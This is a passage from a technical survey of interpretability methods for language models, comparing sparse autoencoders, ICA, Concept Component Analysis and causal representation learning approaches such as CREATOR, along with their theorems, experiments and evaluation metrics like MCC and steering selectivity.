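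Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. A clear label is therefore weak evidence that a feature isn't just a product of one training run, and this also applies to the labels in *ICA Lens*.

This instability matters for control as well as interpretation. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) points out that if two runs learn different features, the same intended change to a concept alters the activations in different ways.

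*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* is more optimistic. It proposes that an SAE too small to learn every feature learns the most common ones, and that larger SAEs add rarer ones. To test this, the researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features.

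The two sets of results are compatible. A small SAE contains mostly common features, while Paulo and Belrose's large SAEs contain many rare ones, and the features found in only one run were the rarest. The studies also used different kinds of model, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* also reports some encouraging results on overlapping features. As the SAEs grew, narrower features sometimes replaced broad ones, but the broad features returned in the largest SAEs. The theory predicts this only if the number of active features is set appropriately, which is difficult because nobody knows the true number.

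### Making sparse autoencoders more stable

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary may not be enough. Two SAEs can have the same dictionary and rebuild activations equally well, but use different features to do so, as with the two explanations of (1, 1). They identify three obstacles to stability and propose a remedy for each:

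- Most SAEs allow only positive strengths, so they may need two opposite directions for one property. The remedy, AbsTopK, keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, whatever their signs.
- Features that the SAE uses together may have similar directions, which makes their strengths hard to separate. The remedy is a penalty on overlap. For n features whose directions have dot products G, it equals the sum of the squared entries of G, divided by n, minus 1. The penalty is 0 if all the directions are perpendicular.
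- A standard encoder calculates the code in one nearly linear step, which may not find the best code. The remedy is an encoder that refines the code over five steps.

They also prove that two SAEs will have nearly the same dictionary and codes if the reconstruction error is small, the overlap between directions is limited, and the combinations of active features are varied enough. The theorem requires, among other things, that no two features always occur together.

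The overlap penalty would help in the example of the cause and its effect, because it is 0 for the true directions and 0.5 for the dictionary with the diagonal. But this works only because the true directions are perpendicular. If a network stored a cause and its effect in similar directions, the penalty would push the learned directions away from the true ones.

On simulated data, the three remedies together worked almost perfectly. The researchers generated activations with 768 entries from 4,096 random directions, and measured the overlap between the features that two runs used for the same activation. The overlap rose from 0.11 for TopK to 0.997. The results for real activations from Pythia-160M were much less clear:

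| Version | Reconstruction error | Overlap of active features | Similarity of dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| AbsTopK with overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| AbsTopK with overlap penalty and five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

No version beat TopK on both reconstruction error and the overlap of active features between runs. Allowing negative strengths gave the most stable features but slightly worse reconstruction. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error, but the active features overlapped least between its runs. The average numerical difference between codes from different runs did fall, from 0.49 to 0.30. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, no version beat TopK on both measures either.

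Nelson and colleagues blame the remaining instability on the difficulty of training the five-step encoder. Another possible reason is that the simulated activations were exact sparse mixtures, while real ones may not be.

### Concept Component Analysis

*Concept Component Analysis* (ConCA) uses the same model of text as Liu, Gong and colleagues' theorem about the final layer, in which concepts such as tense and topic generate the words. But its main theorem uses the log probabilities of individual concepts instead of those of their joint settings:

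x ≈ Aℓ + b

where ℓ lists the log probability of every value of every concept, given the context. Ten yes-or-no concepts therefore need only 20 entries instead of 1,024. The proof has four main steps:

1. As in Roeder and colleagues' proof, the log ratio of the probabilities of two next tokens is linear in the activation.
2. Bayes' rule expresses the same log ratio as a weighted sum of the log probabilities of all the joint concept settings, plus a constant and an error term.
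3. If the output vectors of the tokens are varied enough, we can solve these equations for the activation.
4. If the context almost determines the concepts, the log probability of a joint setting is close to the sum of the log probabilities of the individual concepts.

The theorem also requires individual tokens to imply similar concept probabilities, so that the error term in step 2 disappears.

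Step 4 is least reliable for linked concepts. Suppose that, given some context, two concepts are both absent with probability 0.99 and both present with probability 0.01. The context leaves little uncertainty, as the theorem requires. But the log probability that both are present is −4.6, while the sum of the two individual log probabilities is −9.2. The approximation therefore works well when both concepts are absent, which is likely, but badly when both are present, which is unlikely. The paper's argument covers only the likely settings, although the sum in step 2 includes them all.

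The researchers checked the assumption of low uncertainty with 27 concepts, such as the difference between "accept" and "accepts" or between English and French. In the two larger Pythia models they tested, a classifier trained on the activations usually left less than 0.15 bits of uncertainty about the concept (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). However, the inputs were single words, whose form often reveals the answer. Longer texts can leave much more uncertainty about concepts such as the writer's attitude.

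ConCA resembles an SAE, with two main differences. Its encoder is linear apart from a normalisation step, and it applies the sparsity penalty to an approximate exponential of the code instead of the code itself. It uses the exponential because the code's entries represent log probabilities. A log probability of 0 means certainty, so a concept that is clearly present should have an entry near 0. Taking the exponential turns the entries back into probabilities, most of which should be small.

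To test the method, the researchers trained a classifier for each of the 27 concepts and correlated its output with the best-matching learned feature. On Pythia-2.8B, the best version of ConCA had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.76 for the best SAE and 0.71 for a TopK SAE. The gap was larger on Pythia-70M, at 0.73 for ConCA and 0.65 for the best SAE. Each method had 32,768 features to choose from, so some good matches would occur by chance, and the differences between methods are more informative than the correlations themselves. The researchers also took the exponential of every feature first, which makes sense for ConCA but has no clear justification for SAEs.

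Other tests gave mixed results. When the researchers trained classifiers on a handful of examples from 113 datasets, ConCA's features often did better than SAE features, but the differences were not statistically significant. ConCA did better on nearly all eight tasks in which the test data differed from the training data. In a simulation with five yes-or-no concepts linked by a random causal graph, its features had an average correlation of 0.81 with the output of trained classifiers, compared with 0.64 for an SAE.

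None of this establishes that ConCA recovers the individual concepts uniquely, because the theorem guarantees only a linear mixture, as the researchers acknowledge. Sparsity could make the answer unique if A met conditions like those on the spark or the overlap of directions, but they say it is unclear whether A does.

Even perfect recovery would not give causal variables directly. The log probabilities that a concept is present and that it is absent determine each other, so neither could change without the other. They also measure how strongly the text indicates a concept, which may differ from whatever caused the text.

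### Choosing a method

ICA is a good choice for a first look at an unfamiliar layer because it needs only about a million activations. By comparison, each SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the whole collection took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. ICA also suits researchers who want to adjust a few broad properties of the output. They should repeat the fit from several random starts and keep the components that recur.

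An SAE is better for finding rare or narrow concepts, because it can have far more features than the activation has dimensions. Researchers relying on a particular feature should train several SAEs with different random starts, sizes and numbers of active features, and check that the feature appears in most of them. They should be especially careful with two features that have similar directions but are never active together, since one may be a cause and the other the same cause merged with its effect. Failing to find a concept with an SAE doesn't show that the model lacks it, because another run might have found it.

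ConCA is worth trying at the final layer for measuring how strongly a text indicates a concept. Researchers will need pairs of texts that differ only in that concept to check which feature, if any, measures it.

None of these methods is enough on its own to find causal links between features. ICA may return noise terms, and a sparse dictionary may merge causes with their effects. Either can still be a first step that reduces the activations to a manageable number of variables. Separating those variables further requires more information, such as interventions, data from several environments, or the text pairs used by sparse shift autoencoders, which differ in a few concepts.

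## Using data shifts and causal structure to find concepts in language models

A single pool of activations is rarely enough to identify the causal variables in it, so several recent methods for language models use additional information. This information may be a set of texts filtered for a concept, pairs of texts, the model's own behaviour, the order of the tokens, or several styles of writing. Each method has a theorem stating what it would recover from unlimited data under certain assumptions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* notes that the practical question is whether those assumptions hold where people use the method.

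### Filtered datasets

Theorems about interventions usually require about one intervention per hidden variable. A text may have thousands of hidden variables, and nobody can intervene on most of them. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) therefore try to recover only a few chosen concepts, using filtering instead of interventions. A user could start with a general collection of product reviews, then build further datasets by keeping mostly reviews with a certain level of a concept, such as positivity.

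A concept here is a weighted sum s of the hidden variables, which need not be causal or interpretable themselves. In the simplest case, the filter keeps a text with a probability proportional to exp(−½(s − b)²), where b is the level the user wants. Compare how likely a text is in the filtered dataset and in the general one. The log ratio of the two probabilities is

−½(s − b)² + constant

This depends on the text only through s, so a neural network that learns to tell the two datasets apart has to learn something about s. One filter is not quite enough, because the formula gives the same value for texts equally far above and below b. A second filter at another level removes this ambiguity. With b = 0 and b = 2, the difference between the two log ratios is 2s plus a constant.

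In general, n concepts require the original dataset and n + 1 filtered ones, however many hidden variables the texts have. Five concepts, for example, require seven datasets in total. A filter may act on several concepts at once, and the user doesn't have to know which. But for any two concepts, one dataset must be filtered on the first and not the second, and another on the second and not the first. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that the value of each concept can be recovered up to order, scale and a constant shift.

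Filtering gives less causal information than intervening. In the chain y₁ → y₂ → y₃, selecting samples with a high y₂ also raises the average of y₁, because a high y₁ often produces a high y₂. The log ratio still depends only on y₂, which makes y₂ easy to isolate, but the ratio would be the same if the arrow pointed the other way. The published version of the paper, *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, acknowledges that the approach needs fewer datasets but gives up causal meaning. The filter also determines which concept the method recovers. If a doctor selected patients by total cholesterol, the method would recover total cholesterol, even though it is ambiguous what changing total cholesterol means.

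To apply the theorem, Rajendran and colleagues train a network to distinguish each filtered dataset from the general one. The network's last layer has the quadratic form above, which forces the layer before it to represent the concepts. In simulations with two to four concepts and three to eight hidden variables, the recovered concepts had average correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones.

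Their experiments on real models don't use this algorithm. One studied CLIP, which matches images with captions. A caption such as "a dog" acts as a filter on images, so CLIP's training data roughly resemble the data in the theorem. The researchers used labelled pictures of simple objects to find directions in CLIP's activations for properties such as shape. On new pictures, cubes, cylinders, balls and ellipsoids had clearly different values along the shape direction. The values from two CLIP models were also approximately linearly related, as the theorem predicts. This supports the idea that such concepts are linear, but the researchers had used labels to identify them.

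In the other experiment, Rajendran and colleagues tried to make the language model LLaMA 7B more truthful. An existing technique, Inference-Time Intervention, shifts the model's activations by the average difference between those for true and false answers. They argue that if the answers are varied enough, their other differences average out, leaving only truthfulness. That would fail if, for example, true answers were usually longer. The researchers' own version gives more weight to training examples that resemble the current text. On multiple-choice questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, accuracy was 25.7% for the original model, 28.8% with the best earlier version and 29.5% with theirs. The gain was small, and their version also moved the model's predictions further from the original ones (a divergence of 0.41, compared with 0.27).

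### Pairs of texts that differ in several concepts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts, but not all of them. In one example, the first text describes a pretty, pink, round, matte frame and the second an ugly, grey, round, metallic one. Only the shape and the object stay the same.

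If activations are a linear mixture, the difference between the two activations is

x′ − x = A(y′ − y)

Concepts that stay the same within a pair cancel out of the difference between the pair's activations. An activation can therefore contain more concepts than dimensions, as in superposition, provided that the concepts that vary within pairs have linearly independent directions. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) is a linear encoder and decoder trained to reconstruct these differences from a code with few nonzero entries. In theory, the average number of nonzero entries must not exceed the true average number of changed concepts. In practice, training limits the sum of the entries' absolute values instead, because this is easier to optimise.

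Sparsity helps because mixing two concepts usually makes the code less sparse. Suppose that only two concepts vary, with changes c₁ and c₂, and compare the true code with one that replaces c₂ by c₂ − c₁:

| Pairs in which | Nonzero entries in (c₁, c₂) | Nonzero entries in (c₁, c₂ − c₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first concept changes | 1 | 2 |
| Only the second concept changes | 1 | 1 |
| Both change by different amounts | 2 | 2 |
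| Both change by the same amount | 2 | 1 |

If the sizes of the changes vary continuously, the last row almost never occurs and the true code is sparser. The theorem then recovers each varying concept up to order and scale. But if both concepts always change by the same amount when they change together, the wrong code can be as sparse as the true one or sparser. Joshi and colleagues' theorem excludes changes that take only a few possible values, yet some concepts in language seem to change this way, such as the language of a text, which is usually either English or French.

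The pairs must also be varied enough that, for any two concepts, some pairs change the first without changing the second. The concepts can be correlated, but the condition fails if an effect changes whenever its cause does.

In tests on the final layer of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers matched the learned features with known concepts and averaged the correlations. The first three rows use simple texts written for the purpose, and the others use existing datasets:

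| Data | SSAE | Best SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two concepts, up to two change at once | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changes at a time | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Gender in biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The SSAE beat the SAEs everywhere, but the only large gap was for correlated concepts. Each pair in that dataset changed a single concept, and such pairs are much more informative than the ones the method is meant for. When two concepts could change at once, the SSAE's advantage was 0.05. Linear probes, which use labels, did much better than the SSAE on the last three datasets, so a user who already has labels has little reason to use an SSAE just to measure a concept.

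Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the SSAE's directions could steer a model. An SSAE direction for translating English into French, learned from words about occupations, worked on words for household objects, while the SAE directions did no better than simple baselines. With prompts about professions associated with men, the SSAE's gender direction made Gemma write female pronouns at a lower steering strength than an SAE direction did.

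The theorem requires the code to have one entry for each varying concept, but in the experiments it usually had as many entries as the activation, so these results are less closely tied to the theorem than they seem. When the code had more entries than there were varying concepts, it matched individual concepts much less well, but steering was more accurate. Accurate steering is therefore weak evidence that the method has separated the concepts.

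A user would need many pairs of texts, which a language model could generate. Joshi and colleagues suggest that pairing random texts from a dataset would also work. Random pairing is convenient but risky, because the concepts that vary across the pairs could easily outnumber the entries of the activation vector.

### Concepts that separate a model's behaviours

ICA and ordinary SAEs may find features that have no effect on the model's output. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) look only for concepts that explain a chosen behaviour. In their main example, a model reads short biographies and predicts whether each person has a six-figure income. It usually answers yes for lawyers and doctors, and no for painters and teachers. For accountants and lecturers, it answers yes more often if the person is a man. Grouping the biographies by the probability of "yes"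 gives four behaviour classes, which depend on two concepts, occupation and gender.

The method assumes that the log odds of the behaviour classes are linear in the concepts. As in the theorems about the final layer, this is enough to recover the concepts up to a linear map. To separate the concepts, it also assumes that each one is the only difference that matters between some pair of classes. For that pair, replacing the concept's value with one from the other class must sometimes change the behaviour, and replacing any other single concept must never do so. In the example, gender distinguishes the two middle classes, and occupation distinguishes the highest class from the lowest.

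Goyal and colleagues turn these assumptions into a training procedure:

1. Compress the final activation into a short code, with one entry for each concept.
2. Train the code to predict the behaviour class.
3. For each pair of classes, look for two examples whose codes differ in only one entry, and train the network to make that difference as exact as possible.
4. Require the differences to cover every entry of the code.

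If the assumptions hold, the entries of the code are the concepts up to order and scale. In simulations with two or three concepts, the average correlation between the entries and the true concepts was between 0.89 and 0.99. Two baselines without the third step scored between 0.60 and 0.86, although their codes contained nearly all the information about the concepts. The difference was smallest for three concepts with the most complicated mixing, where the scores were 0.89 with the third step and 0.86 without it.

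The researchers then used real biographies with simulated answers that depended only on gender and occupation, and report that the method recovered the true factors. Finally, they studied when Llama 3.1 8B refuses requests. They grouped prompts into three classes by the probability of refusal and learned a code with two entries. The prompts included harmful ones, harmless ones and ones that only look harmful, but they did not use these categories in training. Nobody knows the true concepts behind the refusals, so the researchers could not check the assumption that a single concept separates each pair of classes.

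That assumption fails if a behaviour has two alternative causes, as it does under many safety rules. Suppose a model refuses any request that is violent or illegal. Adding either property to a harmless request causes a refusal, so neither is the only concept that matters.

The method also never changes an activation. If the biographies of female accountants mentioned part-time work more often, the code could track part-time work instead of gender and predict the behaviour almost as well. Joshi and colleagues point out that the method doesn't provide steering vectors either, so researchers would need another way to change the concepts it finds. To use the method, they would need prompts that produce a range of behaviours, the model's response probabilities, and a way to group these into classes.

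### The order of the tokens

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, use only activations, but keep them in the order of the text. With a delay of one token, their model is

y(t) = By(t − 1) + My(t) + n(t)
x(t) = Ay(t)

B describes how concepts at one token influence concepts at the next, and M describes influences between concepts at the same token. The full model also allows longer delays.

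Without M, this is the model used for brain recordings, where time delays separate mixing from causation. With M, some effects occur within one time step, so ICA on the prediction errors recovers only the product A(I − M)⁻¹. Song and colleagues' main theorem therefore guarantees recovery of the noise terms up to order and sign, but of the concepts only up to a linear map.

They also claim a stronger result for a sparse M, that the individual concepts can be recovered if every concept that influences others at the same token influences at least one that no other concept influences. But a preference for a sparse M cannot be enough to recover them. Any model with links within a token has an equivalent without them, in which the concepts are (I − M)y and the mixing matrix is A(I − M)⁻¹. The equivalent model's own M is zero, which is as sparse as possible.

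In practice, the method also favors a sparse B, which sometimes rules out the equivalent model. Suppose that three concepts form the chain y₁ → y₂ → y₃ within each token, and each also depends on its own value at the previous token. The true model has five links, two within tokens and three between them, while the equivalent model has six, all between tokens. With only y₁ and y₂, however, both models have three links, so counting links doesn't distinguish them.

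Song and colleagues extend an SAE so that it not only reconstructs the activations but also predicts each concept from the others and from earlier tokens. Training pushes the remaining noise terms to be independent and penalises links between concepts. The method is designed for thousands of concepts, while they report that earlier methods of this type could handle at most hundreds. They tested it on large simulated datasets that met their conditions and on activations from real language models, where they report finding meaningful relationships between concepts.

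The assumptions are doubtful for real models. The theorem allows no more concepts than the activation has dimensions, which excludes superposition. It also uses the same B throughout a text, while a language model's attention changes how much each earlier token matters depending on the context. Song and colleagues defend the linear model as a useful approximation that is simple enough to compute.

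The arrows are also hard to interpret. A link in B can describe how concepts follow one another in the text. But neither it nor an arrow between features of the same token can describe a direct step in the computation, because the model normally computes each layer from the layer before it.

### CREATOR

In *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, Chen, Liu and Wang (2026) try to recover the causal graph as well as the variables. Their algorithm, CREATOR, uses several environments in which all the causal mechanisms may change. It has the same guarantee as LiNGCReL, but the noise terms may have the same distribution, and their distributions may change between environments. CREATOR requires only that the noise terms are independent and that at most one is Gaussian. This suits data from several laboratories, whose instruments may produce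 different types of noise.

As with LiNGCReL, the graph and the mixing must stay the same, the weights of the causal links must vary, and there must be at least as many environments as hidden variables. The user must also know how many hidden variables there are.

The leaking sensors illustrate how the algorithm works. They record y₁, y₂ and y₃ + y₁, where y₁ → y₂ → y₃. Suppose both causal links have weight 1 in the first environment, 2 in the second and 3 in the third.

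**Finding a root.** A root is a variable without causes. CREATOR runs ICA in each environment and treats every component as a candidate root. In the first environment, the candidates are x₁, x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₁ − x₂, which equal the three noise terms. CREATOR then tests each candidate in all the environments by predicting every sensor from it with a linear model and checking whether the prediction errors are independent of the candidate.

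The candidate x₁ passes in every environment because it always equals y₁. The candidate x₂ − x₁ passes in the first environment, where it equals n₂. In the second environment it equals n₁ + n₂, and the error in predicting x₁ is also a mixture of n₁ and n₂. With non-Gaussian noise, two such mixtures cannot be independent, so the candidate fails. With real data no candidate passes perfectly, so CREATOR chooses the one with the least total dependence, measured by HSIC.

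The algorithm projects out y₁ by subtracting from each sensor the part that y₁ predicts. This leaves n₂ in the second sensor and a mixture of n₂ and n₃ in the third. Now y₂ has no remaining causes, so the same search finds it next, and then y₃. This gives the causal order, but the recovered variables may still contain earlier ones. Once y₁ is removed, x₂ and x₂ + 5x₁ look identical, so the algorithm could return either as the second variable.

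**Pruning.** CREATOR starts with an arrow from every variable to every later one, then removes those the data do not support. Suppose that the recovered variables are simply the three sensors. The algorithm writes each noise term as a weighted sum of them. For n₃, the weights are:

| Environment | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | 1 |

The algorithm keeps the arrow from y₂ to y₃ because the x₂ column is not a multiple of the x₃ column. The x₁ column is −1 times the x₃ column, so the algorithm attributes it to mixing and removes the arrow from y₁ to y₃. In general, an arrow stays only if its column is not a weighted sum of the columns for later variables. Like LiNGCReL, CREATOR would wrongly remove a real link whose weight was the same in every environment.

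The last step, disentangling, looks for shared directions among the weights of the noise terms, much as LiNGCReL does. As with LiNGCReL, this recovers y₁ and y₂ up to scale, but the third variable may still contain its surrounding parent, y₂.

Chen and colleagues compared CREATOR with LiNGCReL on 50 random models for each number of hidden variables (2, 3, 5 or 7), with 1,000 samples per environment. CREATOR recovered both the graphs and the variables more accurately, even when the noise met LiNGCReL's assumptions. But with five variables, CREATOR scored only 0.67 to 0.74 on recovering the variables, depending on the pruning threshold. A score of 1 would mean that each recovered variable contained only the true variable and its surrounding parents. Weak causal links made the causal order unreliable, and errors in the order usually made the recovered variables worse.

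CREATOR's reported performance also falls little as the noise approaches a Gaussian distribution. All the distributions tested were Gaussian or fairly close to it, so the comparison does not show how much CREATOR gains from clearly non-Gaussian noise.

### The story test

To try CREATOR on language models, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 and DeepSeek write 900 short stories in each of three styles: news, fairy tales and plain text. Each story had a background, a condition and an ending. The researchers treated these parts as the three hidden variables and the styles as the environments. Based on common sense, they expected the background to influence the condition and the ending, and the condition to influence the ending.

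They gave the stories to six language models, recorded the activations from the last layer, and used random projections to reduce the activations for each story to 30 numbers. CREATOR and LiNGCReL then estimated three variables and the arrows between them. The number of models in which each method recovered each expected arrow was:

| Arrow | CREATOR | LiNGCReL |
|---|---|---|
| Background → condition | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
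| Condition → ending | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Background → ending | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Total | 15 of 18 | 8 of 18 |

CREATOR recovered the whole expected graph for Llama Guard, Llama 3.1 Instruct and TinyLlama. LiNGCReL did so only for Llama Guard.

The comparison favours CREATOR, but the test has a serious flaw. With three variables and no loops, a graph can have at most three arrows, and the expected graph has all three, so a method cannot lose points for adding a false arrow. CREATOR starts with every possible arrow. If its pruning step never removed any, it would get a perfect score whenever it had the right order. A method that always drew three arrows and chose the order at random would recover nine of the 18 arrows on average, one more than LiNGCReL did. CREATOR's score of 15 suggests that it picks up some information about the order, although the six models were given the same stories,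 so they are not independent tests.

The labels for the variables are also uncertain. The language models that wrote the stories also supplied two or three keywords for each background, condition and ending. Chen and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the recovered variables from the activations for these keywords. They labelled the variable that was easiest to predict from the background keywords as the background, then used the background and condition keywords together to choose the condition. They labelled the remaining variable as the ending without checking whether it was related to the endings.

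Even if the labels are right, only the background is recovered without mixing. In the expected graph, the background is a surrounding parent of the condition, and both are surrounding parents of the ending. Under the theorem, the recovered "condition" may therefore contain some of the background, and the recovered "ending" may contain some of both. Changing one of these recovered variables in the model could change several parts of the story.

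The theorem also requires three variables to account for everything in the 30 numbers. But stories differ in their characters, vocabulary, length and mood as well, and each of these probably affects the activations. The model may also represent stories differently depending on their style, which would violate the assumption that the mixing stays the same.

Chen and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a broader evaluation. A more informative version would include stories in which one arrow should be missing. For example, the researchers could choose the background and the condition independently at random, then ask a model to write an ending that follows from both. Any arrow the method drew from the background to the condition would then be an error.

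### What to collect

The methods need quite different data, and some data that are easy to collect do not meet the assumptions:

| Method | Data to collect | A common way to get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rajendran and colleagues | A general dataset and at least n + 1 filtered versions for n concepts | Filtering on two concepts only together |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | Pairs of texts that differ in some concepts | Pairs that differ in almost everything |
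| Goyal and colleagues | Prompts, with the model's responses grouped into classes | Classes that two different concepts can separate |
| Song and colleagues | Activations for every token of many texts, in order | Shuffling the tokens, as for an ordinary SAE |
| CREATOR | At least as many environments as hidden variables, with the same mixing | Environments that differ only in how common each concept is |

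Filtering makes sense for someone who can already recognise the concepts, perhaps by asking a language model to rate each text. The ratings should be on a scale rather than yes-or-no, because the theorem requires filters at different levels.

Text pairs are more useful than behaviour classes if the concepts are unknown. To make the pairs, a user can ask a language model to rewrite a text while changing a few properties by varying amounts, in many combinations. Behaviour classes need no rewritten texts, but they suit a narrower question, such as why a model refuses certain requests.

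Of these methods, only CREATOR is proven to recover the full graph without further restrictions on the links, but its data are the hardest to obtain. It needs environments that differ in how strongly one concept influences another. A collection with more sad stories and one with more happy stories would not be enough if a sad background affected the ending equally strongly in both. With only a few environments, the texts must also vary in only a few concepts, so the user would probably have to write them for the purpose.

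## Testing whether a recovered feature is a causal variable

A recovered feature is a causal variable only if someone can change it without directly changing the others, and the change has effects of its own. Most published checks measure something weaker, such as whether the feature correlates with a known concept. A feature can do well on these checks and still alter several concepts at once when someone steers it.

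### Agreement between runs

The weakest useful check is to repeat the method from different random starts. This can reveal features that appear in only one run, as many features of large sparse autoencoders do, but it won't catch mistakes that occur in every run, such as merging a cause with its effect.

A readable label adds little evidence that a feature is a causal variable. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automatic labelling can give high scores even to features of networks with random weights.

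### Correlation with known variables

Researchers who know the true variables, usually because they generated the data, can calculate the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For each true variable, they find the recovered feature with the highest absolute correlation, then average these correlations. An MCC of 1 means the method recovered every variable up to order and scale.

Lower values are hard to interpret when the true variables affect one another. Suppose that y₁ = n₁ and y₂ = y₁ + n₂, where the noise terms are independent with variance 1. The MCC for three possible pairs of recovered features is:

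| Recovered features | Best correlation with y₁ | Best correlation with y₂ | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ and y₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| n₁ and n₂ | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| y₁ + y₂ and y₁ + 2y₂ | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

ICA would return the noise terms, which include y₁ exactly but have an MCC of only 0.85. Neither of the two sums is a true variable, but their MCC is 0.94 because a sum of two positively correlated variables correlates strongly with both. An MCC above 0.9 therefore does not rule out substantial mixing.

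### Separation from other concepts

A set of scores called DCI-ES gives more detail. Researchers train classifiers to predict each concept from the features, and record how much each feature contributes. The scores are:

- **Disentanglement**, which is high if each feature helps to predict only one concept
- **Completeness**, which is high if each concept depends on only one feature
- **Informativeness**, which is high if the features together predict the concepts accurately
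- **Explicitness**, which is high if simple classifiers are enough

Let pⱼ be the share of a feature's importance that belongs to concept j. The feature's disentanglement score is 1 + Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, where the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. With two concepts, a feature with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.53, and one with equal shares scores 0.

A representation can have perfect informativeness and explicitness scores even if it recovers the concepts only up to a linear map, so each feature may still mix several concepts. If the disentanglement and completeness scores are also perfect, each concept has its own feature.

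Mueller and colleagues used both kinds of score in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (December 2025). They wrote a grammar that generates sentences with four known properties: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). To make two properties correlate, they repeated sentences in which both occurred, such as positive sentences about science. They did this only in the data for learning features, and left the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, unchanged.

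The researchers compared several types of SAE, including TopK SAEs and sparse shift autoencoders, with linear probes trained on labels. Their baselines were the raw neurons and an SAE with random weights. Probes had the highest MCC until the correlation between the two properties exceeded 0.9. Among the methods without labels, sparse shift autoencoders were the best or close to it.

The MCC of the sparse shift autoencoders stayed steady even when the two properties always occurred together. Mueller and colleagues say that the theory predicts this, but the theorem for these autoencoders requires pairs of texts in which one concept changes without the other. There would be no such pairs if the properties always occurred together, so something else probably explains the result.

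All the SAEs scored highly on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but poorly on completeness. Most features responded to a single concept, but a probe typically needed about ten features to reach its best performance in predicting a concept. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a feature might fail to change its target concept, but would rarely change others.

### Steering one feature and measuring every concept

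Their steering test contradicted this prediction. It had four steps:

1. For each concept value, such as past tense, choose the feature that correlates with it most strongly.
2. Set that feature to five times its highest value in the training data and rebuild the activation. Then add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors do not affect the result.
3. Let the model finish its computation, and use probes on the final layer to measure how the log odds of every concept value have changed.
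4. Divide the change in the target by the total change in the values of the other concepts. The result is the feature's *selectivity*.

When the correlation in the training data was only 0.1, the selectivity scores were:

| Method | Pythia-70M: average | Pythia-70M: best feature | Gemma 2 2B: average | Gemma 2 2B: best feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) SAE | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
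| TopK SAE | 0.84 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

A score below 1 means that the unintended changes added up to more than the intended one. This standard is demanding because the unintended changes are summed over seven to nine other concept values. A feature with a selectivity of 0.45 changes its target three or four times as much as it changes the average unrelated value. But someone trying to change only the tense of a text would often change its sentiment or domain too.

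Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once, to see whether the side effects arose because features interact. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the features hardly interacted. But features that don't interact can still be unselective. Suppose that steering a tense feature raises the log odds of past tense by 2 and of positive sentiment by 1, and steering a sentiment feature raises the log odds of positive sentiment by 2. Steering both raises the log odds of positive sentiment by 3, which is exactly the sum, but the tense feature still affects sentiment.

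The results may overstate the problem in ordinary use. Setting a feature to five times its maximum takes it far outside its normal range, which could disturb concepts that a smaller change would not affect. The features that correlate best with a concept in the input may also be the wrong ones to steer. Mueller and colleagues cite a study in which the features that detected a concept were almost entirely different from those that controlled it in the output. The experiment shows that features with good correlational scores can still give poor control, but it used only four concepts and artificial sentences, so it does not show how often this happens in practice.

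### Features that match but never activate

Researchers often count a feature as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity between its dictionary direction and the true direction is at least 0.90. A feature can meet this standard even if removing it has no effect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested whether features that met the standard also had causal effects.

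Bal trained a small network that represented 22 known features in eight dimensions, then trained two TopK SAEs on its activations. One was a good SAE with four active features per input, and the other was a deliberately poor one with 13. For each pair of a true feature and its best match in the SAE, Bal made three measurements:

- **Activity:** how often the SAE feature is active when the true feature is present
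- **Removal:** how much the network's output for the true feature falls when the SAE feature is set to zero, divided by the average change in the other outputs
- **Steering:** how much that output rises when the SAE feature is switched on and the true feature is absent, with the same comparison

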